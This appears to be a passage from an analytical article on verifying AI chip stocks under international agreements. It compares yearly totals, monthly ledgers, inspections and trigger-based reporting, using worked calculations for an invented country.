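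If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the international agency can change the limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the change needs the approval of both the United States and China.

Baker and colleagues also want states to update their thresholds, but doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent violations that need only a fixed amount of computing. They would use verification mainly to oversee the most advanced AI, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others catch up. They address the use of thousands of chips for several months, which is far above 16 H100e. They also suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limits at half the level that matters, because someone could combine a small violation on declared chips with another on undeclared ones.

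A state that wanted comparable yearly totals could record every chip above a low, fixed limit and apply stricter checks to the larger sites. It could then change the limit for those checks without altering the total.

### Costs and commercial secrets

Baker put the number of large data centres worldwide at between 100 and 1,000 in 2023. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, so even several visits a year to each data centre would have been manageable. A limit of 16 H100e would cover many more sites, including some university laboratories and start-ups. Scher and colleagues propose reducing the number of sites by moving small clusters into larger monitored facilities, where the owners could still use them remotely. That would make inspections cheaper, but a laboratory that had installed its own chips would have to move them to someone else's building.

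A register would also contain information that companies prefer to keep private. It would show which suppliers a company uses, how quickly it is expanding and, through notices of planned transfers, where its next chips are going. Baker and colleagues argue that this is much less sensitive than information about what the chips are doing, which could expose a company's models and algorithms. A rival can't copy a model from a list of serial numbers. The list could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues think governments could reduce that risk through deterrence and physical protection.

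They also suggest that the technology they propose for confidential checks on AI models could protect ownership records. Two governments could load the records into a computer that both have inspected, which would release only a limited answer, such as whether a declaration meets the rules. This method might suit a treaty that caps the number of chips better than an exchange meant for reassurance, where each side wants to see the other's total. The method depends on hardware that both governments trust, and much of the technology is still untested.

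Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak secrets. International inspectors could sample chip makers' sales records instead of reading them in full, and sensitive sites such as military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. But the draft gives the United States and China a direct role in verifying each other's compliance, so it would offer less secrecy than the IAEA does, and American companies would have to expect Chinese officials to learn a good deal about their chips.

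## One country's chips declared in three ways: a worked comparison

A government that reports every chip entering and leaving its territory gives away more than one that publishes a total each January. To see what other states gain from the extra detail, consider an invented country that holds 1 million H100s, and so 1 million H100e, on 1 January. That is a little over a third of ChinaTalk's earlier estimate for China. During the year, the country's companies install 616,000 GB300s, each with about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, and scrap 40,000 of the H100s:

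1,000,000 + (616,000 × 2.5) − 40,000 = 2,500,000 H100e

The government could declare its total each January, which would be 1 million H100e this year and 2.5 million next year. It could instead keep a ledger, reporting its opening stock once and then each month's inflow and retirements. Or it could keep the ledger and let inspectors check it against the chips once a year.

The calculations below assume that the stock grows by the same factor, g, every year. They are illustrations made for this comparison unless a source is named.

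Real growth is less regular. If it were steady, the capacity sold each quarter would grow at the same rate as the stock. Measured by 8-bit arithmetic, the two rates are close worldwide, with sales growing about 2.5-fold a year and the stock 2.6-fold. They differ more for inference capacity. Its stock grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much as those sold a year earlier. The formulas below therefore suit capacity in H100e better than inference capacity.

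### How soon a total needs renewing

After t years, the actual stock is:

actual stock = gᵗ × declared stock

Suppose other states can tolerate an actual stock up to 10% above the declared one. The declaration reaches that limit when gᵗ = 1.1, which gives:

t = ln(1.1) ÷ ln(g)

With g = 2.5, this is 0.0953 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 0.104 years, or 38 days.

Governments also take time to compile and send their figures. If publication takes d years, the stock is already gᵈ times the declared figure when that figure is published. The table shows the effect of a three-month delay. Its last column is for a yearly total at its most out of date, just before the next one is published.

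| Growth factor per year | Time until the stock is 10% above the declared total | Excess on publication, after a three-month delay | Actual stock ÷ latest published yearly total, at worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 38 days | 26% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 50 days | 19% | 2.4 |
| 1.6 | 74 days | 12% | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 191 days | 5% | 1.3 |
| 1.02 | 4.8 years | 0.5% | 1.03 |

The bottom row resembles a launcher force that changes slowly. For chips, a three-month delay uses up the 10% allowance whenever g is above 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. More frequent reporting doesn't help in that case, because even daily figures would always be more than 10% too low if they came out three months late. Negotiators dealing with a fast-growing stock should therefore settle the reporting deadline before the frequency. On the nuclear timetable, where figures can be 61 days old, the invented country's stock would be up to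 17% above the reported one. If each monthly report came out as soon as the month ended, the stock would be at most about 8% above it.

Other states can also adjust an old total themselves. Epoch AI did something similar when it had only partial chip sales for the last quarter of 2025, filling the gap with the average growth rate since early 2024. Suppose other states project a declared total forward at g = 2.5 when the true factor is 2. Their projection becomes 10% too high after:

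ln(1.1) ÷ ln(2.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

The unadjusted total would be off by 10% after seven weeks, so even a poor guess at the growth rate keeps a declaration accurate for about three times as long. But the projection fails if growth suddenly speeds up, and a sudden increase is probably what a rival most wants to know about.

### When retirements start to matter

If the capacity delivered each year grows steadily by a factor of *g*, so does the total ever delivered. Capacity delivered more than *a* years ago therefore makes up a share *g*⁻ᵃ of the total. For chips over four years old and *g* = 2.5, that share is 1 ÷ 2.5⁴ ≈ 2.6%.

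The last column of the next table shows what happens if companies scrap every chip when it is four years old and nobody reports it. The running total then still includes all the scrapped chips.

| Growth factor per year | Share of all capacity delivered that is over 4 years old | Share over 6 years old | Running total ÷ actual stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 1.07 |
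| 1.6 | 15% | 6% | 1.18 |
| 1.2 | 48% | 33% | 1.93 |

When growth is fast, a ledger that ignored retirements would be only a few per cent too high. At g = 1.2, a four-year service life would leave only 52% of all delivered chips in use, so the ledger would show almost twice the real stock. The dispute over service life would also matter, because a six-year life would leave 67% in use.

Epoch AI tested how much service life matters in an earlier estimate of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, using average lives of three, five and nine years. Estimated growth was 2.3-fold a year in each case. The total was about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second with three-year lives and 4 × 10²¹ with nine-year lives. That gap is larger than the 8% share the formula gives for chips over three years old, partly because of rounding and partly because Epoch AI let individual lifetimes vary, so some chips failed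 while they were still a large part of the stock.

If growth slows, the effect on retirements takes a few years to appear. Suppose the yearly growth of total deliveries suddenly drops from 2.5-fold to 1.2-fold. Chips over four years old would make up 5% of everything delivered after one year, 11% after two, 23% after three and 48% after four. It would be safer for a government to record retirements from the start, even though they hardly affect the total yet. If it waited until growth slowed, it might be unable to establish which of its older chips were still in the country.

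### Counting chips instead of capacity

The invented country ends the year with 960,000 H100s and 616,000 GB300s, a total of 1,576,000 chips. Its chip count has grown 1.58-fold, while its capacity has grown 2.5-fold. These proportions are realistic, at least for the biggest machines. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites a finding from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the number of chips and the performance per chip in leading AI supercomputers have each grown about 1.6-fold a year.

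With g = 1.58, a declared chip count stays within 10% of the true count for 76 days, twice as long as a declared capacity, but only because it leaves out improvements in the chips. A government that declared inference capacity would have to update its total every 23 days to stay within 10%, at last year's growth factor of 4.6.

Retirements affect chip counts more than they affect capacity. If chip deliveries grow 1.6-fold a year (g = 1.6), chips over four years old make up 15% of all chips ever delivered. If the capacity delivered grows 2.5-fold a year, those chips make up only 2.6% of all capacity ever delivered. A government that declares chip counts by vintage should therefore report retirements even while its capacity is growing fast.

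### What a yearly check can correct

Now suppose that the country's data centres fail to record 5% of new arrivals. That is 30,800 GB300s, or 77,000 H100e, so the ledger shows 2,423,000 H100e at the end of the year instead of 2,500,000, which is 3% too low. If the mistakes continue, the gap will widen towards 5% of the stock. Correcting the ledger each year would keep the gap from exceeding about 3%.

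To find the mistake, inspectors would pick installed chips at random and look up their serial numbers in the ledger. About 2% of the chips are unrecorded, so the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 30,800 ÷ 1,576,000) ≈ 152

Measuring the error takes far more checks than detecting it. Inspectors would need about 2,900 checks to narrow the unrecorded share to between roughly 1.5% and 2.5%. They could instead detect the problem with 152 checks and then require the operators to carry out a full inventory.

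*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats a limited number of highly structured inspections, focused on counting particular hardware, as a promising precedent for data centres. This approach would fit a treaty that allowed only a few visits a year but, like any inspection of declared sites, would miss chips in an undeclared building.

### Two ways to hide a tenth of the chips

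Suppose the government has always kept 10% of arriving chips off the books. If it retires hidden chips at the same rate as declared ones, 10% of its stock is hidden at any date, however fast the stock grows. If it starts hiding arrivals only after an honest first declaration, the hidden share starts at zero. Ignoring retirements, after t years it is:

hidden share = 10% × (1 − g⁻ᵗ)

Alternatively, the government could hide chips once. It might have 1 million H100e at the start, declare 900,000, and report everything honestly from then on. The cache of 100,000 H100e stays the same size while the country's total stock grows, so its share of that stock is 10% × g⁻ᵗ. The table compares the two methods at g = 2.5.

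| Years after the first declaration | Single cache | Share of the stock | Hidden by leaving out 10% of arrivals | Share of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 H100e | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 100,000 H100e | 4% | 150,000 H100e | 6% |
| 2 | 100,000 H100e | 1.6% | 525,000 H100e | 8.4% |
| 3 | 100,000 H100e | 0.6% | 1,460,000 H100e | 9.4% |

Hiding arrivals produces a much larger secret stock, but the government has to keep smuggling chips in or diverting them from factories, and each shipment may leave a record somewhere else. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers this pattern consistent with chip smuggling, though trade records can disagree for innocent reasons. A cache that existed before reporting began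 involves no new shipments to compare. A false opening figure also stays in a ledger permanently, whereas a yearly total gives the government another chance to include the missing chips.

A cache of unregistered chips can undermine a limit on training even if it hardly affects a comparison of national capacity. This one could repeat Meta's 54 days of Llama 3 training in about nine days, and it is 6,250 times the 16-H100 threshold in the draft MIRI agreement.

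Older chips' share of computing power can shrink while the chips remain in use. In the Nvidia estimate, the Volta generation fell from 96% of Nvidia's computing power at the end of 2019 to 2% at the end of 2024, even though the computing power of the Volta chips in use rose by more than half over that period.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a cache of this size is hard to hide but can't be ruled out. They think a determined government might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They note that researchers using Epoch AI's data could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that most of the other 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

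Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. This favours putting a lot of effort into the first declaration. A thorough search in the first year would deal with the hidden chips, and production and shipping records could then account for new ones. A government that relied only on later ledger reports would check only the chips that were already easiest to check.

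### Comparing the three schemes

| Scheme | What other states learn | What they miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly total | The stock on one date and its growth since the year before | Growth since that date, turnover during the year, and chips the government leaves out | One inventory a year by each owner |
| Monthly ledger | Inflow, retirements and a running total about a month old | A false opening stock, unreported chips, and recording errors, which accumulate | Constant record-keeping, and disclosure of when chips arrive |
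| Monthly ledger with a yearly check | The same, with errors at declared sites corrected every year | Chips at undeclared sites | The ledger's costs, plus inspectors and foreign access to data centres |

The paperwork for a ledger looks manageable. If the 616,000 GB300s arrived in shipments of 1,000, there would be fewer than two shipments a day to record, compared with the nearly six notifications a day that the New START parties exchanged.

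Monthly reporting might also involve only a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If ownership in the invented country were as concentrated, monthly reports from five companies would cover most of its chips. The remaining 29% could belong to hundreds of smaller owners, and reporting it would take more work per chip.

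Nobody knows how accurate such reports would be if someone tried to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concedes this about reporting under the 2023 American order, but still treats the order as proof that governments can administer compute reporting. That gives the order too much credit, since the quarterly rule was apparently never finalized.

### Yearly totals or more frequent reports?

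The best argument for a yearly total is that it reveals less about a country's buying plans. A rival who reads a monthly ledger sees new purchases within weeks, and may be able to work out which company is building and when its cluster will be finished. Monthly figures also fluctuate with delivery schedules, so a rival could mistake two large shipments in one month for the start of a crash programme.

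A government could reduce this problem by publishing only national totals for each chip model, without naming the owners. Inspectors would still need the full list, and a country with only one or two big buyers would have trouble hiding them.

However, a yearly total soon becomes less accurate than an outside estimate. For most individual chip types and quarters, Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend a factor of roughly 1.5 above and below its central estimate. With g = 2.5, the country's actual stock is 1.5 times the declared one after about 160 days, so from June onwards other states might get a more accurate total by estimating it from chip sales. Estimates for a whole country can be much less reliable, as ChinaTalk's were for China, so a yearly declaration from a secretive government could stay useful for longer.

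The case for reporting more often than monthly is much weaker. With g = 2.5, the stock grows about 8% in a month and 0.25% in a day, so switching from monthly to daily reports can remove an error of at most about 8%. Unreported chips could cause a much bigger error. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025, and a government that left them out of monthly reports would leave them out of daily ones too. Money for daily reporting would be better spent on inspections.

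Chips also can't be used until someone installs them. In its Nvidia estimate, Epoch AI assumes a three-month lag between a chip's sale and its first use, although it admits it has little evidence for that figure. If the figure is about right, a monthly report of deliveries would reach other states before most of the new chips were running. Daily reports would make more sense for tracking individual chips, for example if inspectors wanted to stop an operator from moving them between sites to avoid a check.

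### Reporting when the total changes by 10%

A government could also report whenever its stock has changed by a set percentage, as CFE members did for military units. The number of reports a year would be:

reports per year = ln(g) ÷ ln(1 + trigger)

With a 10% trigger, the invented country would report nine or ten times in the year. If its growth slowed to a factor of 1.2, it would report about twice a year, without anyone having to renegotiate the schedule. A 25% trigger would reduce the reports to four a year at g = 2.5, but the last reported total could be up to 20% below the actual stock.

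This seems better than a fixed calendar for a stock whose growth rate may change. Each report would give only the new total, so it would reveal less about individual purchases than a ledger would. If a very large data centre received all its chips at once, other states would hear about it immediately instead of at the end of the month or year.

However, the trigger would save less work than it seems to. To know when the national total had risen by 10%, the government would have to collect frequent reports from the owners and keep a running total, which amounts to keeping a ledger and showing other states only part of it.

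Applying the 10% trigger to each company would reveal much of the detail about buying plans that the national trigger leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a company-level trigger would have required a report on OpenAI about every 25 days.

A national trigger also needs to count arrivals and departures separately, or large movements could cancel out and go unreported. It also needs a yearly report, due even if nothing has triggered one. Otherwise, at a growth factor of 1.02, nearly five years could pass without a report, and other states could not tell whether the stock was stable or the government had stopped reporting.
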